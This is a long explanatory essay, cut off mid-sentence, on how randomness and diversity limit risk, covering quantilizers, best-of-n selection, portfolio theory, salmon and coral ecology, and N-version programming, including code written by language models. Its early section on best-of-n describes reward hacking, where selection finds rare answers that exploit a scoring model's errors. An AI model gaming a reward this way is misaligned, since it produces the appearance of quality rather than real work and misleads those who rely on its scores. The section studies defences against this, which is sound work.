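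Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which is never below zero. The top slice has a total probability of q. The quantilizer chooses within it in proportion to γ, so an action in the slice has probability γ(a)/q and any other action has probability zero. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing action a, the expected harm is therefore

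Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

Suppose one in a million of the trades people make would cause a crash. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent of trades causes a crash at most once in 100,000 decisions, even if all the harmful trades have top scores. With the top 1 per cent, the limit is once in 10,000. A system that always picks the highest score could cause a crash with every decision.

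Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy with a guarantee of this kind. If nobody knows which actions are harmful, the only way to guarantee the limit is to make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within this constraint by raising the highest-scoring action to its maximum probability, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1. A fixed choice has probability 1, so it meets the limit only if the trusted distribution gives that action a probability of at least q. Randomness is useful here because the guarantee has to hold even if an opponent chose where the score is wrong. Someone who could identify the errors would do better to correct the score.

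The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. *When to use quantilization* explains that a teacher may leave some failures out of the score, but only ones the teacher rarely commits. If people's ordinary actions cause harm 1 per cent of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might cause it every time. According to MIRI, quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

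Repeated decisions weaken the limit further. If a system quantilizes ten successive decisions with q = 0.1, a harmful combination of all ten can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. If the harms of separate decisions add up, however, the total is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to sequences of decisions using a similar assumption of independent harms, and gives an efficient way to compute the policy.

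Developers of language models use a related method, best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and the one that a second model scores highest is kept. No answer becomes more than n times as likely as it would be in a single draw, so the limit on harm resembles that of a quantilizer with q = 1/n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-n can still find a rare exploit if it draws enough answers. An exploit that appears in one answer in a thousand has about a 7 per cent chance of appearing among 75 answers and a 63 per cent chance among 1,000.

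*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds the same kind of problem in models that control robots. As the number of candidates grows, the top-scoring action is more likely to be one whose score is too high. One remedy is soft selection, which picks at random among several high-scoring candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies soft selection and a version that randomises the number of answers drawn. Its tuning method looks for a "hacking threshold", past which relying more on the score lowers the true quality of the answers.

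Randomising also limits how often the selection benefits from a good score. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) compares standard best-of-n with a randomised version when scoring errors are normally distributed. As n grows, the average error in the chosen answer's score rises without limit under standard best-of-n but levels off at σᵣ²/σ under the randomised version, where σᵣ is the standard deviation of the errors and σ sets the amount of randomness. When σ equals σᵣ, the randomised choice scores at least as well as an ordinary answer only about 76 per cent of the time, while the figure for standard best-of-n approaches 100 per cent.

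Some evidence favours Yudkowsky's approach of using knowledge instead of noise. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar to the scoring model, because the model is most likely to misjudge those. This method resisted exploitation better than both soft selection and a random number of draws. The experiments used a small language model, with about 3 billion parameters. The method also depends on recognising unfamiliar answers, so an exploit that looked ordinary could still succeed.

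### Rewarding an agent for randomness

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. When the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation, some fixed policy always achieves the highest expected reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning nevertheless adds a bonus for varied behaviour. The agent maximises

E[Σ (r + αH)],

where r is the reward at each step, H is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and α sets the size of the bonus. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this protects the agent against certain changes in its rewards and environment.

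One of the paper's examples has two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1. With α = 1, the agent takes the better action 73 per cent of the time and earns 1.73 on average. An opponent may then change the rewards from r to r′, provided that the two values of exp(r − r′) add up to no more than 2. If an agent always took the first action, its reward could fall from 2 to 1.31. For the agent that mixes actions, the worst case is that both rewards become 1.62. Compared with always taking the first action, mixing earns 0.27 less in normal conditions and 0.31 more in the worst case.

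The opponent in this example can lower one reward only by raising the other, so the agent can always gain by spreading its choices. With a larger budget, the opponent could lower both, and spreading choices would give no extra protection from the part of the loss that both actions share. Desert plants have the same weakness when average rainfall declines and every type suffers.

The second theorem covers changes in how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The opponent again has a limited budget, which it can use for a few large changes or many small ones. The guarantee covers a budget at least as large as the policy's total entropy, so a larger bonus for randomness protects against larger changes. However, the agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward, based on the logarithm of the original one. This reward also includes the environment's unpredictability, which can be hard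 to estimate. Eysenbach and Levine don't show that the method protects against the sets of disturbances that engineers usually consider. The theorem also gives only a lower limit on performance, which may be far below what the agent achieves.

In their experiments, agents trained with the bonus learned several ways to do each task. A simulated robot that had learned many routes for pushing a puck to a goal often got past an obstacle added after training, while one trained without the bonus nearly always hit it. When the researchers moved the puck partway through the task, only the agent with the largest bonus coped with the bigger shifts.

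Adding random noise to an ordinary agent's actions was less effective than training with the bonus. In a navigation task, the noise helped the agent get around a new obstacle but also sent it into areas with heavy penalties. The agent trained with the bonus behaved almost predictably near those areas and varied its route where there was room. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning where variation was safe, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that knowledge produces the benefit.

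Eysenbach and Levine also had agents trained with and without the bonus insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the worst place to move the hole. Both kinds of agent succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the agent trained with the bonus still succeeded, and with larger shifts both failed.

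## When does spreading bets lower the risk, and when does it fail?

Spreading bets does not protect against a loss that all the bets share. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed that the risk of a portfolio of investments depends on how much each one varies and on how they move together.

Suppose an investor owns shares whose yearly return has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Another investment varies twice as much, but it tends to rise when the shares fall, with a correlation of −0.5. Moving a fifth of the money into this more variable investment lowers the portfolio's standard deviation to about 6.9 points.

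### Counting independent bets

Consider n holdings of equal size, each with variance s², where r is the correlation between any two. The variance of their total is the sum of n variances, each equal to s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs². (A covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, and each pair counts twice.) Averaging divides the total by n, and so divides its variance by n². The variance of the average is therefore

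s²[(1 − r)/n + r].

Adding holdings shrinks only the first term, (1 − r)/n. The second term is the risk that the holdings share, and it doesn't change with their number. In a very large population the first term almost vanishes, leaving the ρσ² that biologists use for the variance in a type's success.

Dividing s² by this variance gives the number of independent holdings that would be equally safe, n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Ten holdings with a correlation of 0.3 are as safe as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no number of holdings is safer than about 3.3 independent ones.

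| Correlation | Worth of 10 holdings | Worth of 100 holdings | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

An investor with ten holdings and a correlation of 0.3 between them would reduce risk only slightly by buying ninety more of the same kind. Switching to ten holdings with a correlation of 0.1 would reduce it much more. The same arithmetic applies to fish populations, and to computer programs or AI models that make some of the same errors.

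Markowitz's investor looks one period ahead, finds the portfolio with the lowest variance at each level of average return, and then chooses how much variance to accept. Kelly's gambler reinvests over many periods and wants the fastest long-run growth, and that goal determines how much variance he accepts. When gains and losses are small, the geometric mean return is close to the arithmetic mean minus half the variance, so Kelly's portfolio is approximately one of Markowitz's lowest-variance portfolios.

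The two rules can rank investments differently when one carries a small risk of disaster. Suppose that each year one investment has a 99 per cent chance of multiplying money by 1.1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. A second multiplies it by 1.2 or 0.978 with equal probability. Both have an average factor of 1.089, and the first has a slightly smaller standard deviation (0.109 against 0.111), so someone comparing only averages and variances would prefer it. But anyone who keeps reinvesting everything in it has a 63 per cent chance of losing it all within a century. Its geometric mean is zero, compared with about 1.08 for the second.

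### The salmon of Bristol Bay

Ecologists call the steadying effect of diversity the portfolio effect, by analogy with finance. The best-known measurement comes from the sockeye salmon of Bristol Bay, Alaska, which form several hundred separate populations because each fish returns to its birthplace to spawn. *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species* (Schindler et al., 2010) used five decades of data, which according to Scientific American included the numbers, ages and timing of fish returning to the area's lakes, rivers and tributaries. It compared the variability of the bay's annual returns with an estimate for a single homogeneous population.

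The actual returns were 2.2 times less variable than they would have been without the diversity. Schindler and colleagues estimated that without it, the fishery would have to close ten times as often.

If "variability" here means the standard deviation relative to the average, we can use the variance formula to roughly estimate how independent the populations are. About five equal, independent populations would produce a 2.2-fold reduction, since 2.2² is 4.8. Several hundred populations therefore reduce variability about as much as five independent ones would, which implies an average correlation of about 0.2. That reduction still makes a large difference to the people who fish there.

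The single homogeneous population is hypothetical, but *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* (Moore, McClure and colleagues, 2010) offers a real comparison. It covers Chinook salmon in the Snake River basin in the north-western United States, where human activity has altered the rivers much more than in Bristol Bay. Over 40 years, more than 90 per cent of the populations came to rise and fall more closely with the others, so they lost some of their protection in a way that a count of populations would not show. The Bristol Bay sockeye showed no such trend towards synchrony. Hatcheries expanded in the Snake River basin over the same period and may have contributed, though the timing doesn't prove it.

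Diversity also seems to have a short-term disadvantage. Greene, Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios*, compared nine Bristol Bay populations whose fish differed in how long they spent in fresh water and at sea. Over one or two generations, the more varied populations had fewer surviving offspring per spawning fish. Over longer periods they had more, and their growth was also steadier. Bet-hedging theory predicts this pattern, although other differences among the nine populations could also produce it.

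### Diversity as insurance

In 1999 the ecologists Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau extended this reasoning from populations to species. Under their insurance hypothesis, an ecosystem with more species should be steadier and, on average, more productive when conditions fluctuate.

For example, suppose one grass yields 10 units in wet years and 4 in dry ones, another does the reverse, and both kinds of year are equally common. Either grass alone averages 7. A field always split evenly between them yields 7 every year, which is steadier but no more productive. If the better-suited grass can take over the whole field each year, the field yields 10 every year. Mixing species therefore steadies the yield as long as they do not fail together, but it raises the average only if they can replace one another quickly.

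In *Biodiversity effects under climate extremes intensify with aridity in grasslands*, Sasaki, Hoss and colleagues (2026) tested whether diversity helps most when the weather is worst. They combined 51 grassland and 24 forest experiments in which researchers grew the same species together and separately. For each mixture, they calculated the actual yield minus the yield expected from the single-species plots.

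Diversity raised productivity most in the drier grasslands during years with long dry spells. The species there seemed to use different resources or help one another grow. In wetter grasslands, long dry spells increased the contribution of a few productive species instead. Diversity made little difference in forests during drought, but there were fewer forest experiments, and trees may respond too slowly for these data to show an effect. The grassland result appeared when the researchers measured drought by the longest run of dry days in a year, but not when they used the overall balance of water.

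*Ecological determinants of stability in dryland plant communities* raises a more direct problem for the insurance hypothesis. It covers 40 communities of winter annuals in four climates over 13 years. In every climate, communities were steadier when their species rose and fell at different times (a low r in the variance formula), however many species there were. Having many species to average over (a large n) helped less in the desert and in the wettest climate.

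In an experiment with miniature ecosystems, *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability* found that diversity stabilised the ecosystems overall, but the benefit shrank as species were added. One possible reason is that a community with more species is more likely to contain some that grow very well in good conditions, so it has more growth to lose when a disturbance comes.

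### When the parts fail together

The correlation r is fixed in the variance formula, but correlations often rise in a crisis. Before 2007, American financial firms pooled home loans from many parts of the country and sold claims on the borrowers' payments. Buyers of the safest claims would lose money only if a large share of the loans failed, which seemed very unlikely if problems in different regions were mostly unrelated. Then house prices fell across the country, and borrowers in many regions defaulted at the same time.

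Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default in a given year, and the safest claims on the pool lose money only if more than 20 loans default. If defaults are independent, the chance that these claims lose money is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose that each loan has a 2 per cent chance of default in nine years out of ten, but a 32 per cent chance in the tenth, when house prices fall. The average is still 5 per cent, but the safest claims now lose money about one year in ten.

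The correlation between any two loans in this example is only 0.17 because it covers many good years, when defaults are independent, and a few bad years, when loans default together.

*When Diversification Fails*, a research summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect, reports that correlations across financial markets were much higher when prices were falling than when they were rising, even among funds designed to be unaffected by the market as a whole. Some strategies held up better, partly because they allowed investors to bet on falling prices.

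Coral reefs can lose their diversification in a similar way. Edwards, Charendoff and colleagues photographed 15 plots at Palmyra, a remote Pacific atoll, every year from 2013 to 2021 (*Portfolio Effects and Synchrony in Coral Communities*, 2026). In the first five years, the 12 main groups of coral fluctuated almost independently, with an average correlation of 0.06. Total coral cover stayed near 30 per cent, even through unusually warm water in 2015 and 2016.

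Then crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, arrived in large numbers. All 12 groups declined, and total cover fell from 28.7 per cent in 2017 to 14.8 per cent in 2019. From 2018 onwards the average correlation between groups was 0.31. If the groups had been equally abundant, that change would have left them spreading risk only as well as fewer than three independent groups, down from about seven. The 0.31 comes from only four yearly surveys, so the correlation for any one pair of groups is unreliable, but at 11 of the 15 sites the cover of different corals rose and fell together more than chance would explain.

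### Rare and enormous losses

Spreading bets can raise the risk even when the bets are independent. Suppose a merchant's ship has a 5 per cent chance of sinking. If the merchant splits the cargo evenly between two such ships, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.25 per cent, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 9.75 per cent. A merchant who could not survive the loss of half the cargo would do better to use one ship.

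*Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) shows that spreading bets always makes it more likely that the loss will exceed some sufficiently small amount. Spreading usually makes very large losses less likely. But for some heavy-tailed losses, where extreme values are relatively common, it makes a loss above any given size at least as likely as it would be without spreading.

The standard example is the Pareto distribution. In units where the smallest possible loss is 1, the chance that a loss exceeds x is 1/x^α. Extreme losses are more common when α is smaller. If α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite, so the average loss never converges as more losses are recorded.

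Take two independent losses with α = ½, a case that Vincent traces to work by Embrechts and colleagues in 2002. A person who bears one loss in full has a 1/√x chance of losing more than x. If the person instead bears half of each, integrating over all the combinations of the two losses gives a chance of

√(2x − 1)/x.

This is √(2 − 1/x) times as large, and so larger for every x above 1.

| Loss greater than | One loss in full | Half of each of two losses |
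|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 66% |
| 100 | 10% | 14.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.41% |

Very large totals nearly always come from a single enormous loss. If n people share n such losses equally, one loss has to exceed nx to cost each of them more than x. A loss is less likely to exceed nx than x by a factor of n^α, but each person is now exposed to n losses instead of one. Each person's chance of a very large loss is therefore multiplied by about n^(1 − α). Sharing ten losses roughly triples that chance if α = ½ and cuts it to about a tenth if α = 2.

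*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves that spreading bets raises the risk when the losses are independent, identically distributed Pareto losses with an infinite mean, however the shares are weighted. Anyone who prefers smaller losses is therefore better off taking on one such loss in full than a share of several. Vincent notes that researchers have used distributions of this kind to model damage from nuclear accidents and cyberattacks, and deaths from earthquakes and pandemics.

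Ibragimov and Walden, in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, found that spreading can fail in a similar way even when losses have an upper limit, as all real losses do, provided that the range of possible losses is wide enough. A limit makes the average loss finite, and sharing identical, independent losses then leaves that average unchanged and lowers the variance. But sharing can still raise a person's chance of a ruinous loss, and the lower variance then does little to help them.

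### Safe banks in a fragile system

*Diversification disasters* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2011) applies this reasoning to financial firms that share risks with one another. In its model, the amount of sharing that is best for each firm can be too much for society, depending on how losses are distributed. Less sharing would then lower the chance of a massive collapse.

Spreading bets can fail even without heavy tails. A bank lowers its own chance of failure by diversifying, but if many banks diversify in the same way, several are more likely to fail at once (Beale, Rand and colleagues, *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, 2011).

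Suppose there are two banks and two assets. Each asset independently loses between 0 and 100 per cent of its value, with every percentage equally likely, and a bank fails if it loses more than 80 per cent of its holdings.

| What each bank holds | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| A different asset | 20% | 4% |
| 75% of one asset and 25% of the other, with the banks favouring different assets | 10.7% | 5.3% |
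| Half of each asset | 8% | 8% |

When both banks hold half of each asset, each bank is less than half as likely to fail as before, but both are twice as likely to fail together. Their holdings are now identical, so they always survive or fail together.

Which arrangement is best depends on how much worse a double failure is than a single one. If a double failure does less than four times as much damage, the banks should hold identical portfolios. If it does more than 16 times as much, they should hold separate assets. Between those figures, the uneven split has the lowest expected damage of the three. Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage something like this uneven split, which they call "diverse diversification". In their models, regulators could largely predict the expected damage by measuring the banks' exposure to risk and how much the banks differ.

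### Why the correlation is hard to know

These calculations assume that the correlation, or the chance of a joint failure, is known. In practice someone has to estimate it, which takes a lot of data. If five years of monthly returns give a correlation of 0.3 between two investments, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.05 and 0.5. If every pair had the same correlation, a large portfolio would reduce risk about as much as 20 independent investments at a correlation of 0.05, but only as much as two at 0.5. A portfolio of 100 investments has 4,950 separate correlations, and five years of monthly records provide only 6,000 returns for estimating them.

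Older records would narrow the range only if the relationships had stayed the same. Snake River salmon populations became more synchronised over 40 years, so an average over the whole period would understate how closely they move together now.

Estimating how closely things move together in a crisis is harder still, because it requires records of several crises. In the mortgage example, loans default independently in good years, so an analyst with data only from good years would find a correlation of about zero and a default rate of 2 per cent. Ten years of records have a 35 per cent chance of containing no bad year. For Pareto losses with α of 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the correlation is undefined, although calculating it from any finite set of records will still produce a number.

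Past data cannot show how species will respond to an event that has never happened. The first five years of data from Palmyra included a dangerous heatwave and still gave an average correlation near zero. But the starfish had not appeared in such numbers since monitoring began, so those data could not show how the corals would respond to them together. A biologist who knew what the starfish ate might have predicted that many corals would decline at once, but could not have learned this from the correlations in the surveys.

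## Do separately built programs fail separately?

A backup copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the original, so both fail on the same inputs. In the late 1970s, software engineers proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. A computer then runs all the versions on each input and uses the result that most of them agree on. A set of three versions can fail only if at least two of them fail on the same input.

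Engineers hoped that separately built programs would fail independently, so that their failure rates could be multiplied. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in a million. Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a safety system has to handle about 4,600 demands in a row without failing before engineers can be 99 per cent confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. By the same reasoning, a limit of one failure in a million would take about 4.6 million demands. If failures were independent, engineers could instead test each program a few thousand times and multiply the results.

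### The 1986 experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested whether separately built programs fail independently. Airbus was already using two different programs to control the wing slats and flaps of its A310, and other engineers had proposed the same approach for shutting down nuclear reactors.

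In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers accepted it.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a more heavily tested program. Each program had to produce 241 yes-or-no results per case, and one wrong result counted as a failure. The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of cases.

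Two or more of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

Several students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle at the middle point could be 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all occurred at both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them.

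Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson later reported in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, and a set of three on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the average set of three would have failed on only about one case in a million. Littlewood and colleagues add that some sets of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

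### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a casual classroom exercise. They thought the program was too small, the testing too weak and the programmers too loosely organised. They also pointed to a study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams removed 82 faults from their programs before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

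Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence. Two different mistakes, even in unrelated parts of two programs, can cause failures on the same input, and voting is useless whenever most versions fail together. The UCLA researchers had published no test of whether failures were independent. Their specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, with one of the critics on its team, tested the hypothesis that failures were independent and rejected it.

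The critics were right that student programs of 300 to 1,000 lines are a poor guide to how often professional versions of a large flight-control program would fail together. This makes the amount of overlap uncertain, but it gives no reason to assume that there is none. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied and never claimed that voting was useless. Two decades later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic".

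### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Teams that never communicate can still fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, describe this with a function θ(x), the proportion of all the versions teams might write that would fail on input x. On any one input, the failure of one team's version does not make another's more likely, so two versions both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

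E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here (E[θ])² is the figure for programs that fail independently, and Var(θ) is the variance in difficulty across inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely for most programs.

Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that half of all versions fail on each hard input, while 0.5 per cent of versions fail on each of the others. An average version then fails on 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 1 per cent, of inputs. If versions failed independently, two would both fail on about 1 input in 10,000. They actually both fail on 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005², or about 25 in 10,000. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the chance that a second version also fails rises from 1 per cent to about 25 per cent.

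A vote among three versions would lower the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, whereas the rate would fall to 0.03 per cent if the versions failed independently. Adding more versions would barely help, since the majority would still be wrong on half of the hard inputs. These inputs are like the shared risk in a portfolio, which remains however many investments the portfolio contains.

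Adding versions can raise the failure rate. If 60 per cent of versions failed on the hard inputs, a set of three would fail on about 0.66 per cent of all inputs. With more versions, the rate would climb towards 1 per cent, because a majority vote among many versions would nearly always be wrong on the hard inputs. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting lowers the average failure rate if no input makes more than half of all versions fail.

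In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and only a tenth of versions fail on even the hardest inputs. Voting would need 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but five would be enough if versions failed independently. They had to invent the numbers because nobody had measured how difficulty varies in real programs.

### Different methods on purpose

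In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every team finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the difficulties of an input under two methods, the chance that both versions fail is

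E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood extended a model of hardware failures and found the same possibility.

In the earlier example, suppose the second method has its own 1 per cent of hard inputs, none of which are hard under the first. Each version still fails on about 1 per cent of inputs, but two versions written with different methods fail together on about 0.75 inputs in 10,000, compared with 1 for independent versions and 25 for versions written with the same method.

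This result is difficult to use because engineers rarely know which inputs are hard under each method. If they did, they could test every version on those inputs and correct it. Instead, they have to guess which differences between methods matter.

### One program on millions of computers

Most organisations install the same program on all their computers. An input that makes one copy fail will then make every copy fail, so a thousand copies given the same input are no more reliable than one. In 2003 Daniel Geer and six other security experts warned of this in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. Microsoft's Windows ran on the great majority of desktop computers, so an attacker who found one flaw could use it against nearly all of them. Geer and his colleagues called this a monoculture, by analogy with a field planted with a single crop.

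A failure of this kind happened without any attacker on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update referred to 21 pieces of input, but the installed program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing one from memory it was not allowed to use, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in about 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

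The CrowdStrike update crashed fewer than 1 per cent of Windows computers, but it did great damage because many essential services used the same security product and received its updates at almost the same time. A program's share of the whole market is therefore a poor measure of the danger. An airline with two suppliers of security software could have kept some of its computers running. Sending the update to a few computers first would also have limited the damage, even if every computer ran the same software. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases.

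An organisation with two different systems has to maintain both and train its staff to use both. It also has more kinds of flaw to deal with. As with the merchant's two ships, a second system makes it less likely that everything will be lost at once but more likely that something will be lost. Variety therefore helps an organisation that needs some of its computers to keep working, but it can hurt one whose secrets an intruder could steal through either system.

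Littlewood and colleagues note that writing several versions of a program also means repeating the coding, taking extra care with the specification and coordinating the teams. Airbus used different versions in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against them for the 777. Boeing would have had to restrict conversations between its software and system engineers, and those conversations help to catch mistakes in the requirements that every version would otherwise share.

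A cheaper way to get variety is to run copies of the same program in slightly different circumstances. Some failures occur only when a computer's memory and other tasks are in a particular state, so two copies that run slightly out of step may not both fail. Littlewood and colleagues report that Tandem computers, which ran two such copies, survived 82 per cent of the failures caused by software. In another experiment, researchers took some of Knight and Leveson's programs that had failed and reran them on slightly altered inputs. The chance of a second failure ranged from zero to 99 per cent, depending on the fault.

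### Versions written by language models

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can use tools to write and run programs. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 were run on a million further cases, 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

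The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For three points almost in a line, the first circle can be several times as large as the second. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs had failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the language evidently did not produce a different method in Littlewood and Miller's sense.

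Voting in sets of three lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that N-version programming is useful. However, one very faulty program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and the other 47 averaged only about 173. Voting easily corrects the errors of a single bad program, but it did much less to correct mistakes that several programs shared. About a third of the sets still failed, on about 416 cases on average. The maximum was 419, so most of these sets must have failed on nearly the same inputs.

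*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, with 12 models, 224 programming problems and five languages. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 per cent of the possible gain. Using several languages helped slightly, and varying the instructions to the models made almost no difference.

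Some of this overlap may occur simply because some inputs are harder than others. Nogueira and colleagues' calculation assumes that all the tests for a problem are equally hard, but in Eckhardt and Lee's model, uneven difficulty makes even independently written programs fail together. Uneven difficulty does not easily explain why mixing models helped, though, since every model faced the same tests. Each model also seems to make characteristic mistakes.

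Programs that fail on different inputs can still share a mistake. In one problem, programs had to work out which values on a grid were connected. Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failure among 34 faulty programs, but most came from the same shortcut. Several programs looked only at totals, such as the size of the grid.

No combination of models beat the best single one. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97 per cent, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98. Similarly, in Ron and colleagues' experiment, none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed. Someone who knows in advance which model is best may therefore do better to use it alone, and voting is more useful when nobody knows.

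Both teams used models that were older or smaller than the best available by the end of 2026. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. But when a strong model wrote several programs for the same problem, those programs still tended to fail on the same inputs.

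## Does variety in training prepare an AI system for what nobody foresaw?

Voting among several programs doesn't help when they all fail on the same input. AI developers also train each system under many different conditions, so that it can handle more situations. Lehman and colleagues doubt that this will prepare a system for events nobody has imagined. They think machine learning largely ignores such events, and that biological evolution handles them much better.

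In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes of North America in ships' ballast tanks. The species had never lived there, yet it spread rapidly and clogged water pipes. By contrast, Lehman and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that they found it hard to imagine a self-driving system trained only in the United States succeeding in Britain without further training.

### Two ways to prepare for the unknown

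Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach to machine learning "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect many problems, add others they think might arise, and train one system until it handles them well. They then release it and hope that what it learned will carry over to problems they missed. When it fails at something new, they add that problem to the next round of training.

Under "diversify-and-filter", many different solutions exist at once and new ones keep appearing. As problems arise, the solutions that can't cope with them disappear, so nobody has to predict the problems. Lehman and colleagues see this pattern in evolution, in competition between companies and in science, where experiments eliminate theories.

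They credit evolution's robustness to four conditions:

- A lineage has to persist indefinitely, so selection eventually removes those that do well only for a while.
- New ways of living keep appearing. Each amounts to a bet on the future, although no organism plans it.
- Species form part of one another's environment, so a new adaptation in one creates unforeseen problems for others.
- Any part of an organism can change, including the way it learns.

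Standard evolutionary algorithms, which improve computer programs or designs by mutation and selection, rarely meet these conditions because the candidates all compete at one fixed task and soon become alike. Lehman and colleagues therefore don't propose replacing other kinds of machine learning with these algorithms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) supports their argument and recommends combining ordinary optimisation, for problems that people can define, with an open-ended search that supplies new ideas and goals.

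### What reinforcement learning leaves out

The criticism is aimed mainly at reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error. Researchers usually assume that the agent will work in the same environment it trained in. Lehman and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by their size and thickness, and then finds a new kind that falls between the two groups. A neural network will classify it anyway, by its resemblance to the known kinds. Leaving the mushroom alone would be wiser, but an agent that has met only known species has had no reason to learn caution about new ones.

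Reinforcement learning also usually has a limited time horizon. The agent maximises

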